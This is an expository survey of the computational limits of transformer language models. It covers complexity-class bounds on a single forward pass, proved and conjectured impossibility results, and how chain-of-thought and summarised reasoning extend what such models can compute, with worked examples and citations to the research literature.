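Directed connectivity is complete for NL because a map of one-way streets can represent any computation that uses little memory. A procedure with c log n bits of memory has only about n^c possible states. If each state is a junction and each permitted step is a street, some run of guesses succeeds exactly when a route leads from the starting state to an accepting one. A transformer that found such routes in one pass could decide everything in NL. Repeated squaring solves the problem if depth can grow to about (log n)².

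In circuit evaluation, the input describes a circuit and the values of its input bits, and the task is to decide whether the circuit outputs 1. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo treat this as the primary P-complete problem in *Limits to Parallel Computation* (1995). A polynomial-size circuit can represent a polynomial-time computation, with each level of gates updating the machine's memory by one time step. The described circuit may be a chain of 1,024 gates, each taking the previous gate's output as input. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction of a transformer that evaluates circuits uses two layers per level of gates, so 80 layers built this way can evaluate only 40 levels.

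A model whose number of layers grew with (log n)² could solve graph connectivity, but if NC differs from P, it still could not evaluate every circuit.

### Which linear equations are P-complete

Merrill and Sabharwal also list "solving linear equalities" as P-complete. This holds if the unknowns must be nonnegative. Without that condition the problem is in NC, so it is not P-complete unless NC equals P.

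With the sign condition, equations can encode a circuit. A NOT gate with input a and output y becomes y = 1 − a. An AND gate with inputs a and b becomes three conditions: y ≤ a, y ≤ b and y ≥ a + b − 1. Non-negative helper unknowns turn these into equations, for example y + s = a in place of y ≤ a. If a and b are both 1, y must be 1, and if either is 0, y must be 0. With one more equation setting the circuit's output to 1, the system has a solution exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Solving such systems is a form of linear programming. *Linear programming is log-space hard for P* (Reiss, Lipton and Dobkin, 1979) proved that linear programming is hard for P.

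A linear system Ax = b with no sign condition can be solved quickly in parallel. If A is an invertible n × n matrix, its inverse is a weighted sum of the powers I, A, A², …, A^(n−1). A circuit can compute these powers by multiplying in pairs, and can find the weights with similarly small depth. The total depth is about (log n)².

Ordinary linear systems are still probably too hard for one pass, because they can encode the problem of finding whether a route exists on a street map. Each street has an arrow for its direction and an unknown amount of traffic. At every junction, inflow must equal outflow, except that one unit enters the map at the start and leaves at the destination. If amounts may be negative, traffic can run against the arrows, so the equations have a solution exactly when a route exists if every street is treated as two-way. Deciding whether such a route exists is complete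 for L, so a transformer that solved all ordinary linear systems in one pass would imply TC0 = L. If amounts may not be negative, a solution exists exactly when there is a route that obeys the arrows.

The claim about a single pass therefore still holds after the correction, assuming the conjecture that TC0 differs from L. The correction does change what to expect from a deeper model, because depth of about (log n)² is enough to solve ordinary equations but not sign-constrained ones, unless NC equals P.

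### Parity with hard attention

The oldest limit that needs no conjecture is Hahn's 2020 result that no transformer with unique hard attention and a fixed number of layers computes parity for all input lengths. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits so that the first layer's heads attend to them. Each first-layer vector then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits. Repeating this for every layer leaves an output that depends on at most c unfixed bits, where c does not grow with the input length. Once more than c bits are unfixed, at least one of them has no effect on the output, yet flipping it changes the parity.

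The argument works only for problems in which fixing a few symbols cannot force the answer. Hahn notes that a hard-attention transformer can easily check whether a string consists only of ones, because a single zero makes the answer no and one head can look for it. Checking whether brackets match meets the condition, and hard-attention transformers fail on it too.

The constant c grows rapidly with the number of layers. In Hahn's proof, removing a layer with H heads replaces c by c(2^c kH + 1), where k is a sufficiently large integer. With one head and k = 10, c goes from 1 to 21 after one layer and to about 440 million after two. The theorem is unconditional, but its proof rules out nothing at ordinary input lengths.

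It also does not extend to softmax. For softmax, Hahn shows that changing any one symbol other than the last shifts the final vector by at most a constant divided by the input length, so the model's confidence on parity approaches chance as inputs grow. The model could still be correct every time, but by a tiny margin. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) report in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* that two-layer softmax transformers can solve both parity and bracket matching.

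### Composing functions listed in the prompt

One unconditional limit that does cover softmax concerns composing two functions, which means looking up the result of one table in another. For example, a prompt might list each pupil's teacher and each teacher's home town, then ask for the home town of one pupil's teacher. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) that a single layer must sometimes get such questions wrong if the functions have more entries than the layer has parameters. Chen and colleagues (FOCS 2025) extended the idea to any fixed number of layers.

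The problem has L functions z₁, …, z_L, written out as tables, a starting value i₀ and a query w = (w₁, …, w_(L−1)). The model must compute i₁ = z₁(i₀), then i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), then i₃ = z₃(w₂, i₂), and so on up to i_L. For example, suppose L = 3, i₀ = 2 and w = (2, 1). If z₁(2) = 1, the model next needs z₂(2, 1), and if that is 5, the answer is z₃(1, 5). The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, z₃, z₂, z₁, followed by the starting value and then the query. Each table is much shorter than the one before it in the prompt, so the last one needed is the longest.

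The proof replaces the transformer with a group of players, each holding one part of the prompt and able to compute anything from what they know. Communication runs in L rounds, one per layer:

1. Each player sends everything they know to the players holding earlier parts of the prompt.
2. Each of those players sends back a reply of at most 2Hdp bits for every token the asking player holds. H is the number of heads, d the length of each head's vectors and p the precision.
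3. The asking player keeps the replies. The players who answered forget the request.

The player with the query must answer after the last round. The forgetting corresponds to causal masking, under which the vectors at earlier positions do not depend on later tokens. The limit on replies corresponds to attention, where each head passes on only a weighted sum and its normaliser. Since the players have unlimited computing power, the result holds for any choice of feed-forward block, position vectors or layer normalisation.

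When L = 1, the player with the query does not yet know i₀ when the only round begins, so the reply about z₁ has to work for every possible i₀. If z₁ is a table of 1,024 entries, each with 1,024 possible values, there are 2^10,240 possible tables. If the reply has 2,048 bits, at least 2^8,192 of them must share a reply. Any two tables that share a reply differ at some entry, and if i₀ points to that entry, the player gives the same answer for both and is wrong for at least one. For more layers, Chen and colleagues repeat the argument round by round, each time keeping a large set of tables that the players further along cannot tell apart.

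By the theorem, L layers cannot solve the problem if Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), provided L grows no faster than roughly log log n. For fixed L, the width Hdp must grow at least as fast as a power of n. A model with L + 1 layers can solve the problem with one head per layer and vectors whose length is a power of log n, because the last position can look up one value in each layer. A one-layer model can solve it by writing out the intermediate values as a chain of thought.

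This result has little bearing on real models because, at realistic layer sizes, it applies only to extremely long prompts. For one layer, the exponent is 1/16, so at n = 131,072 the theorem applies only if Hdp is at most about 2. A layer with 64 heads, vectors of length 128 and 16-bit numbers has Hdp = 131,072. With one such layer, the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 2^272 tokens, and with two, at least 2^4,352. The true thresholds may be far lower, but nobody has proved that.

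### Encoders, decoders and the order of the prompt

Language models are decoders, or transformers with causal masking. In an encoder, every position has access to the whole input. Chen and colleagues show that an encoder solves the composition problem with at most 2 log₂ L + 1 layers and small width. For L = 16, nine layers are enough for an encoder, while a decoder with 16 layers still needs width that grows like a power of n.

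The encoder's first layer copies the query to every position. Each table entry then points to a specific entry in the next table, and later layers can double the length of these links, from one step to two, then four, then eight. A decoder cannot do this because the query comes after the tables. If the prompt began with the query, or repeated the tables after it, a decoder could use the same doubling despite its masking. The theorem therefore limits composition for this prompt order, not in general. This matters when assessing a deployed model, because a user may be able to remove the limit by rearranging the prompt.

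### Logarithmic depth and the two-ring conjecture

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) study a related task in which the links run backwards through the text and no query arrives late. One hop goes from a letter to its last earlier occurrence and returns the letter right after that occurrence. In "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to "b", and a second hop from that "b" leads to "c". A masked transformer can make k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, one head and constant width, so six layers are enough for sixteen hops.

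Sanford and colleagues argue that shallower models fail by comparing transformers with a network of computers that work in rounds. Each computer can store and exchange only a small part of the input per round, but its own computation is unlimited. Such a network can reproduce L layers of a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to L, if the transformer is narrow enough. A standard conjecture is that the network needs at least about log N rounds to distinguish one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes. Under this conjecture, a transformer needs a number of layers proportional to log k to follow k hops, for suitable ranges of k and width. It likewise needs depth proportional to log D to determine connectivity, where D is the largest distance between connected nodes, and that depth is also sufficient.

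Unlike TC0 ≠ NC1, which concerns circuits, this conjecture concerns communication. It also implies how depth must grow, not only that constant depth is insufficient. But the constant of proportionality is unspecified, so the result doesn't establish whether 80 layers are enough for a given map.

### Why stronger proofs are hard to find

Existing circuit lower bounds are too weak to show that a problem is beyond a single forward pass. The best ones for constant-depth threshold circuits show that some problems with inputs of length n need n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires (connections between gates) at depth d, for a constant c > 1, which is only slightly more than n. Simulating one attention layer takes about n² wires, so a problem could need more wires than these bounds require and still be easy for a transformer.

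Proving stronger limits on encoders would also prove new limits on circuits, because Chen and colleagues show that encoders can simulate circuits. They consider symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many inputs are 1, as with majority and parity. An encoder with 6L layers and Hdp proportional to (s/n)² can reproduce any circuit with L levels of these gates and s wires. If some problem required an 18-layer encoder to have Hdp of at least n^ε, three-level symmetric circuits for it would need about n^(1 + ε/2) wires. No non-trivial bound is known even for three-level circuits with a number of wires proportional to n. The construction lets the weights differ between positions. If the weights are the same at every position, a bound follows from how little information they contain, but it gives no information about attention.

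Hahn identifies a similar obstacle for Boolean formulas. Proving that no fixed-depth softmax transformer evaluates every formula correctly would separate a version of TC0 from NC1. The composition theorem avoids these obstacles only because masking stops information from flowing from later positions to earlier ones.

### Grading a claim

| Claim about a fixed number of layers | Grade | What it depends on |
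|---|---|---|
| One pass stays within TC0 | Proved | Logarithmic precision, or polynomial precision with standard feed-forward blocks |
| Parity is impossible with unique hard attention | Proved | Does not hold for softmax |
| L layers cannot compose L functions | Proved | Masking, query last, Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)) |
| The five-cup problem is impossible | Proved under a conjecture | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Ordinary linear systems are impossible | Proved under a conjecture | TC0 ≠ L |
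| Directed connectivity is impossible | Proved under a conjecture | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Circuit evaluation and sign-constrained equations are impossible | Proved under a conjecture | TC0 ≠ P |
| Many hops need logarithmic depth | Proved under a conjecture | The two-ring conjecture, small width |
| Five trained layers manage 8 hops but not 16 | Only observed | Small models, texts of 100 letters |

The last row comes from an experiment by Sanford and colleagues, who trained models with two to six layers and 500,000 to 5 million parameters. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could learn, in line with the formula. But a failed training run does not show that no suitable weights exist, and a different model may succeed. The failures of ChatGPT and GPT-4 that Merrill and Sabharwal cited in 2023 are evidence of the same grade, and newer models have since replaced both.

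Sanford and colleagues write in their introduction that matching parentheses and evaluating Boolean formulas are impossible at constant depth. For softmax transformers, the first claim is false, since two layers are enough to match parentheses, but the second holds if TC0 differs from NC1.

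## What chain-of-thought steps add

The limits on a forward pass apply to each pass separately, but a model that writes a chain of thought makes many passes, each using the tokens from earlier ones. In their paper on chain of thought, Merrill and Sabharwal measure how much these extra passes add by comparing transformers with Turing machines.

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a control unit with finitely many states and one or more tapes made up of cells. At each step it reads the cell under each of its heads, writes a symbol there, moves the heads by one cell and changes its state. TIME(t) is the class of problems that such a machine solves in a number of steps proportional to t(n), where n is the input length. SPACE(s) is the class it solves with a number of cells proportional to s(n). CoT(t) is the class of problems that some transformer with a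 fixed number of layers solves in t(n) decoding steps, each of which is one forward pass that adds one token. The central result has three parts:

- TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t)
- CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)
- CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), up to factors of log n

The first part means that a transformer can carry out t steps of any Turing machine using t tokens. The second means that a machine can reproduce whatever the transformer does with t tokens using memory for about t symbols, plus a few pointers to positions in the input. The third means that a machine can do this in about t² + n² steps. Once the chain is at least as long as the input, t tokens therefore let the transformer do at least t steps of ordinary computation and at most about t². Merrill and Sabharwal note that improving the first or second part by more than a factor of log t would be a major advance in complexity theory.

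### Two earlier results

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, gave the first proof that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. Their model is an encoder-decoder transformer that uses hard attention and stores exact fractions of any length. At each step, the decoder feeds back a whole vector of these fractions instead of a token from a fixed vocabulary, so one step can return an unlimited amount of information. The proof does not cover language models that must fit each step's result into one token.

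*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies transformers with ordinary tokens and logarithmic precision on two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. Both tasks use arithmetic modulo a prime, so that every number is a single token. If TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can give the answers directly. If the transformer writes out a derivation first, five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations, with five heads per layer and a width that does not depend on the input length.

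At each step of a derivation, the model performs one operation and copies the rest of the expression. Modulo 11, for example, it would write 2 × (3 + 4) − 5 = 2 × 7 − 5 = 3 − 5 = 9. Feng and colleagues explain the gain by "effective depth". Each step depends on the one before, so the whole computation is a circuit whose depth grows with the length of the chain. They prove a similar result for a general form of dynamic programming, a method that splits a problem into overlapping subproblems and reuses their solutions.

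Copying makes these chains long. Not counting brackets, an expression with 100 operations has 201 tokens and gets two tokens shorter with each line, so the derivation takes about 10,000 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions avoid the copying.

### One token per transition

A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number of states. Its next state depends on the current state and the next symbol. Tracking the five cups takes an automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement. A transformer can simulate any automaton by writing the new state as a single token after each transition.

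The earlier series of four shuffles was A, B, A backwards, B backwards. The input has a start marker at position 0 and the shuffles at positions 1 to 4. Each state token is a five-digit number that gives the current places of the cups that started at places 1 to 5, in that order.

| Position of the pass | Token at that position | Shuffle it fetches | Token it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B backwards | None | 12345 |
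| 5 | 12345 | A, from position 1 | 23451 |
| 6 | 23451 | B, from position 2 | 15243 |
| 7 | 15243 | A backwards, from position 3 | 54132 |
| 8 | 54132 | B backwards, from position 4 | 35214 |
| 9 | 35214 | None | No |

The last pass writes "no" because 35214 differs from 12345. Every row uses the same layers with the same weights. In the middle four rows, the feed-forward block looks up the new state in a table with 120 × 4 = 480 entries, whose size doesn't depend on the number of shuffles. So if TC0 differs from NC1, a chain about as long as the input lets a transformer solve a problem it cannot solve in one pass.

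The difficult part is fetching the right shuffle. At position 7, the model has to identify the current transition as the third and then find the third shuffle. It gets the count by averaging: each state token attends equally to the start marker and all earlier state tokens, with a value of 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere. The first state token therefore gets 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. Each shuffle in the input does the same with everything to its left, so the third shuffle also gets 1/3. The model then has to find the shuffle whose average equals that of the current state token.

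### The layer-norm hash

Attention cannot directly select the key that equals the query, because each score is the product of the query and a key, so larger keys get higher scores. With 1/3 as the query, the keys 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 give scores of 1/3, 1/6, 1/9 and 1/12, so the first shuffle would get the highest score.

Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation. Their layer-norm hash turns two numbers x and y into a vector of length 1:

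φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / √(2x² + 2y²)

The product of two such vectors, made from the numbers q and k, is

φ(q, 1) · φ(k, 1) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

This equals 1 if q = k and is smaller otherwise, because (q² + 1)(k² + 1) exceeds (qk + 1)² by (q − k)². With q = 1/3, the four keys now give scores of about 0.894, 0.990, 1 and 0.997, so hard attention puts all its weight on the third shuffle.

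Scaling both arguments by the same positive factor also leaves the hash unchanged, since φ(x/i, 1/i) = φ(x, 1) for any positive i. This lets the transformer compare averages with different denominators, as the simulation of a Turing machine requires.

### Simulating a Turing machine

The contents of a Turing machine's tapes can grow without limit, so no single token can hold them. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer instead records only the changes. Each token gives the state the machine enters, the symbol it writes on each tape and the direction each head moves. There are finitely many such combinations, so a fixed vocabulary covers them. To choose the next token, the model has to use the recorded changes to reconstruct which symbol is under each head.

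Suppose a machine has made these five steps on one of its tapes, with the head starting at cell 0:

| Step | Cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | x | Right |
| 2 | 1 | y | Right |
| 3 | 2 | z | Left |
| 4 | 1 | w | Left |
| 5 | 0 | x | Right |

The model produces the token for step 6 in three stages.

1. **Find the head.** Counting a move to the right as +1 and a move to the left as −1, attention adds up the moves: 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The head is at cell 1.
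2. **Find the last write.** Attention searches the earlier steps for those that wrote to cell 1. These are steps 2 and 4, and the later one counts, so the cell contains w. If no step has written to a cell, it is blank. On the input tape, the model fetches the input symbol at the head's position instead.
3. **Apply the machine's rule.** The feed-forward block looks up what the machine does in its current state when it reads w.

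The second stage needs the hash φ because attention computes averages rather than sums. Averaging over the chain alone gives 1/5 before step 6, 1/3 before step 4 and 1 before step 2, although the tape head is at cell 1 each time. The model can also compute the factors 1/5, 1/3 and 1, and hashing each average with its factor gives the same vector, since φ(1/5, 1/5) = φ(1/3, 1/3) = φ(1, 1).

Steps 2 and 4 now match equally well. To make attention choose the later one, the model subtracts a small penalty from each score. The penalty for the token at position i is roughly proportional to 1/i⁴, and one layer can compute it from 1/i, 1/(i − 1), 1/(i − 2) and 1/(i − 3). It favours later tokens but is too small for a write to a neighbouring cell to outscore an exact match.

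The simulation uses one token per machine step, plus one for each symbol of the machine's output. It works without position vectors, whereas the 2021 journal version of Pérez and colleagues' proof needed i, 1/i and 1/i² as inputs at position i. It makes three idealising assumptions. The first is average hard attention. The second is strict masking, where a token attends only to earlier tokens and not to itself, because otherwise the search for the last write would return the current token. The third is that each layer can select part of a vector before normalising it, while standard models normalise the whole vector.

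### Why t tokens cannot do much more

The two upper bounds come from two ways of running a transformer on a Turing machine, and neither needs the idealising assumptions.

For the time bound, the machine stores the keys and values from every position on its tapes. It makes n + t passes, each over the key-value pairs stored so far, which number at most n + t. For each pair, it multiplies and adds numbers of about log n bits, which takes few steps. The total is about (n + t)², which is at most 2(n² + t²). With 1,024 input tokens and 1,024 chain tokens, each attention head in each layer processes about 2.1 million pairs.

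To keep memory low, the machine stores only the t generated tokens between passes. One pass is in TC0, and everything in TC0 can be computed in logarithmic memory, so each pass needs about log(n + t) memory. After a pass, the machine writes down the resulting token, erases its working and starts the next pass from scratch. This repeats a lot of work, but the memory used never exceeds the space for the t tokens plus the workspace for one pass.

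Combining the upper and lower bounds gives a class for each chain length:

| Decoding steps | At n = 1,024 | Enough for | Cannot go beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Nothing known beyond one pass | L, by the memory bound; TC0, by a tighter argument |
| Proportional to n | 1,024 | Every finite automaton; everything a Turing machine does in linear time | Time of about n² and memory proportional to n |
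| Proportional to n² | 1,048,576 | Directed connectivity | Time of about n⁴ and memory proportional to n² |
| Polynomial in n | n^k for some fixed k | All of P | P |

The last row is an exact match. With n^k tokens, a transformer can do anything a Turing machine can do in n^k steps, and a Turing machine can simulate that transformer in about n^(2k) steps. Both counts are polynomial, so transformers with polynomially many chain-of-thought tokens can solve every problem in P, including circuit evaluation, and none outside it. Merrill and Sabharwal describe this as the first exact characterisation of a type of transformer by a standard complexity class.

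The entry for directed connectivity uses depth-first search, which follows each path as far as it can and then backs up. This takes linear time on a computer that can jump to any memory cell. A Turing machine takes about n² time because it has to move its heads cell by cell. Merrill and Sabharwal think that a transformer may need fewer tokens than this, since it can also jump. The number of tokens needed for a particular problem is a separate question from which problems can be solved with a given number of tokens.

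### Checking all short chains at once

Merrill and Sabharwal's memory bound places chains of logarithmic length in L, but they left open whether such chains could solve L-complete problems that one pass cannot. Li and colleagues tightened the bound by showing that if single passes stay within TC0, so do chains whose length is proportional to log n. Chains this short therefore cannot solve L-complete problems unless TC0 equals L.

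The proof replaces the chain with a circuit that tries every possible chain in parallel. Suppose the model writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1, and then its answer. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible chains, and the circuit checks whether the model would write each one. The first token must be the one the model produces from the input, the second must be the one it produces from the input and the first token, and so on. All these checks can run at the same time because the circuit takes the earlier tokens from the proposed chain, so no check depends on the result of another. A model that always picks its most probable token would write exactly one of these chains, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it.

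Chains with the same beginning can share checks, so the circuit needs 1,023 copies of a forward pass to check tokens and 1,024 to compute answers, and it is only a few gates deeper than a single pass. In general, there are n^c possible chains of c log₂ n binary tokens. This number is polynomial in n, so a constant-depth majority circuit of polynomial size can check them all. With n binary tokens there are 2^n possible chains, too many for a polynomial-size circuit to check this way.

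This result concerns growth with input length, so it gives little assurance about a real model limited to ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 131,072 = 2^17 entries, there are n^17 possible chains of log₂ n tokens. That is polynomial, but for n = 1,024 it is about 10^51. The circuit also isn't a transformer of the original size, so the result does not imply that the model could have answered in one pass. An 80-layer model that generates ten tokens and then an answer makes eleven passes, which is 880 layers of serial computation instead of 80.

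### One token per gate

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound that counts circuit gates instead of machine steps. For any polynomial T, a softmax transformer with a fixed number of layers, constant precision and vectors of length proportional to log n can use T chain-of-thought tokens to compute anything a circuit of T gates can compute. The circuit can use NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates.

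Each token is the value of one gate. The vector that marks a position stores what the next gate is and which two values it uses. Their example has two inputs and two gates. Gate 3 reverses input 1, and gate 4 is the AND of input 2 and gate 3. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the computation goes as follows:

1. At position 2, the stored instruction is "NOT of 1". Attention fetches the value 0, and the model writes 1.
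2. At position 3, the stored instruction is "AND of 2 and 3". Attention fetches 1 and 1, and the model writes 1, which is the circuit's output.

The vectors need logarithmic length because they contain gate numbers, and 20 bits are enough to number a million gates. The circuit's depth doesn't affect the number of tokens. Every gate gets its own forward pass, so a million gates take a million tokens whether they are arranged in a single line or side by side.

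With polynomially many tokens, these transformers compute exactly the problems that have polynomial-size circuits, a class called P/poly. This class contains all of P and some problems that no algorithm solves, such as the halting problem when a string of n ones stands for the nth program. Merrill and Sabharwal's models reach only P because they use one set of weights for all input lengths. Li and colleagues allow a different set for each length, so the position vectors can store a different circuit for each n, even if no algorithm could find those circuits. The power beyond P comes entirely from this stored information, which someone would have to put into the model beforehand.

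The position vectors in effect hold the program. A circuit with a million gates needs about a million vectors, each with its own instruction, and a different task needs a different set. A trained language model uses the same position vectors for every task, so the theorem is weak evidence about what such a model can do.

Li and colleagues also have an exact result for wider models. With logarithmic precision and polynomial width, T chain-of-thought tokens give a transformer the same power as a circuit with T + 1 gates, each of which may compute any function in TC0. Each forward pass acts as one gate, and the chain connects the gates in series.

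### Softmax and rounding

Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation relies on hard attention, which selects the highest score, however small its lead. In the layer-norm hash, the scores for neighbouring positions i − 1 and i differ by only about 1/(2i⁴), or 5 × 10^(−13) at position 1,000. Numbers can represent this difference if their bit count grows logarithmically with sequence length, with a large enough constant factor, but a fixed format eventually cannot. In 32-bit arithmetic, the neighbouring position's score rounds to 1 from about position 65 on, which makes it indistinguishable from an exact match.

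Softmax makes the problem worse because it always gives some weight to the lower scores. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses the fact that if the best score leads by β, softmax weights over n positions differ from hard attention by at most 2n·e^(−β) in total. For 131,072 positions, a lead of about 14 keeps the difference below 1/4. The hash's lead at that distance is about 2^(−69), so the model would have to multiply its scores by roughly 10^22, which no realistic set of model weights does.

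In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) avoid the search for a tape cell by simulating a counter machine, which has a few whole-number counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Such machines can compute everything that Turing machines can. They suit softmax because averaging makes it good at counting. Each chain token names one transition, and a counter's current value is its starting value plus the changes made by all transitions so far.

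For example, one of their machines decides whether a string has an even number of a's by repeatedly subtracting 2 from the count. For a string with four a's, the chain is "subtract, subtract, accept". With five, the count goes from 5 to 3 to 1 to −1, where no rule applies, so the machine never accepts.

Counting works without position vectors if the order of the input symbols carries no information, but it does not work for all inputs. Jiang and colleagues prove, for example, that this type of model cannot recognise palindromes, however long its chain. They therefore add a relative position encoding, which adjusts each attention score according to the two positions involved. The same encoding works for every machine. The model writes dummy tokens until the length of the whole text, written in binary, encodes where each symbol occurs in the input. For an input of 20 symbols, the text must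 grow to at least 2^21 tokens, about two million, before the computation begins.

Jiang and colleagues thus show that one set of softmax weights can in principle run any program, but not that it can do so efficiently. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, Jiang and colleagues' simulation needs exponentially many tokens, and the number of bits per value is proportional to the simulated running time. Jiang and colleagues leave the connection to complexity classes such as P to future work. Their construction also relies on some idealisations, including attention scores that grow with log n.

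Brösamle and Eckstein get close to practical conditions by giving up fixed depth. Their transformer uses softmax, rounds its values and attention weights to a few bits, and needs a number of tokens proportional to the number of machine steps, but its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the longest running time it has to handle. Before the conversion to softmax, every value inside the network is −1, 0 or 1, and positions are binary numbers spread over several components. Attention scores therefore differ by whole numbers before the usual division by √d, and a moderate scaling factor is enough to make softmax behave like hard attention. After each attention step, an extra feed-forward block moves every value that is off by at most 1/4 back to −1, 0 or 1, so errors do not build up across layers.

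This construction needs more layers to find the last write than the hash construction does. The model finds the latest matching token by binary search, determining one bit of the token's position per layer. For a context of up to 131,072 tokens, this takes 17 layers, plus the layers that compute the head positions. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

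The four ways of simulating t machine steps compare as follows. All entries except "constant" describe growth.

| Construction | Attention | Layers | Bits per number | Weights to store | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Average hard | Constant | log t | Constant | t |
| Li and colleagues | Softmax | Constant | Constant | t (log t)² | t log t |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Constant | t | Constant | Exponential in t |
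| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | log t | log log t | (log t)³ | t |

No row combines softmax, constant depth, low precision, a fixed set of weights and an efficient chain. Brösamle and Eckstein leave open whether the logarithmic growth in model size is necessary. This gap matters less than it seems when assessing a particular model, because the logarithm of any realistic chain length is small. Their construction may apply to a model with dozens of layers that writes 100,000 tokens, so it is unsafe to assume that softmax or 16-bit rounding stops such a model from carrying out a long serial computation.

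### Chains with summaries

Some systems let a model replace its earlier reasoning with a summary and continue from there. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that when a model simulates a Turing machine this way, the model's size and context length depend on how much memory the machine uses, not on how long it runs. Each summary records the machine's whole configuration, meaning the contents of its tapes, its state and the positions of its heads.

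Suppose a machine uses 500 cells and runs for a million steps. A plain chain needs a context of about a million tokens. With summaries, the model can start from a 500-token summary, write 500 steps and write a new summary, so its context never exceeds about 1,500 tokens. The run takes 2,000 segments and about two million generated tokens, twice as many as the plain chain. Summarising after every step would raise the total to about 500 million. Brösamle and Eckstein therefore make the working part of each segment about as long as the summary it starts from.

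Once a model can summarise, a cap on context length therefore limits only how much it can store at once, while a cap on total tokens limits how long it can compute. If the number of segments is unlimited, a context of polynomial length is enough for every problem solvable in polynomial memory. This includes all of NP, because a machine can test proposed solutions one after another and reuse the same memory each time. A delivery round with 30 stops has 30! possible orders, about 2.7 × 10^32, so testing them all would exceed any practical limit on total tokens even though the context would stay short.

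## How many chain-of-thought steps a problem needs

A cap on chain-of-thought tokens excludes a problem only if every chain that solves it is longer than the cap. The constructions described so far show only that a chain of a certain length is enough, and a shorter one may exist. For example, Feng and colleagues' derivations take about 10,000 tokens for an expression with 100 operations. But a Turing machine that uses a tape as a stack can evaluate such an expression in a number of steps proportional to the expression's length, and so can a chain. A cap of 5,000 tokens would rule out the derivation, but a shorter chain could still solve the problem.

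A lower bound on a Turing machine's running time doesn't imply one on chain length either, so a minimum chain length has to be proved separately. For example, a Turing machine needs at least n steps to check that n bits are all 1, because it has to read them all, but a transformer can do this without a chain, because a single attention head can detect a zero.

### Linear minimums under hard attention

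*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves lower bounds on the number of chain-of-thought tokens needed for four problems. The proofs assume unique hard attention and a number of layers and heads that stays fixed as inputs grow. The width, position vectors and weights may change with the input length, the chain's vocabulary may grow, and the feed-forward blocks may compute any function. The proofs don't rely on unproved conjectures. The bounds apply to the worst case, so some inputs may need fewer tokens.

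| Problem | Minimum length, up to a constant factor | Best chain given |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | The parity of each successive prefix, n tokens |
| Middle digit of the product of two n-digit binary numbers | n | About n log n tokens, for the whole product |
| Median of n numbers | n | The lower half of the numbers in rising order |
| Whether a route exists on a map with E one-way streets and V junctions | E log V | Breadth-first search, about E log V tokens |

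One might think the result for parity is obvious, since every bit matters and a head attends to only one position. But every bit also matters when checking for all ones, and there one head is enough, because the whole input determines which position the head selects. The proof has to show that heads cannot use this trick for parity. It extends Hahn's method of fixing some input bits in advance:

1. Fix a share of the input bits so that every vector at an input position depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with n.
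2. Take the pass that produces the first chain token. For each head in turn, find the position that could reach the highest score on any remaining input, and fix the bits (at most c) that make it reach that score. The head now selects this position whatever the other bits are.
3. With H heads in each of L layers, this fixes at most cHL further bits, and the token is then the same for all remaining inputs. Repeat this for every later token.

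A chain of T tokens requires fixing at most cHLT input bits in this way. If T grows more slowly than n, then for large enough n most of the input bits are still free, yet the answer can no longer change. This can't happen if the chain computes parity, because flipping any free bit changes the parity.

The other problems contain parity in some form. The middle binary digit of a product is the parity of many products of single digits, adjusted for carries. In 101 × 111 (5 × 7 in binary), the digit in the fours place comes from 1 × 1, 0 × 1 and 1 × 1. Two of these are 1 and nothing carries from lower places, so the digit is 0. Carries complicate this in general, but fixing a small share of the digits still cannot determine the result. Addition does not have this difficulty, and hard attention can do it without a chain.

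A street map can also encode parity. Each bit gets two streets, which lead from an "even" and an "odd" junction to the next such pair. If the bit is 0, each street joins junctions with the same label, and if it is 1, the streets cross. A route from the first "even" junction to the last "odd" one exists exactly when the number of ones is odd. This encoding gives a minimum number of steps proportional to the number of streets. The theorem of Amiri and colleagues gives a larger bound, E log V, which is about the length of the written list of streets. TC0 circuits can solve maps of this kind easily, so the bound does not come from the conjectured hardness of directed connectivity.

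If AC0 circuits can solve a finite automaton's problem, a hard-attention transformer needs no chain of thought for it. Otherwise, the chain must grow in proportion to n. AC0 circuits can't track five cups, so a chain with one state token per shuffle is the shortest possible in this model, up to a constant factor.

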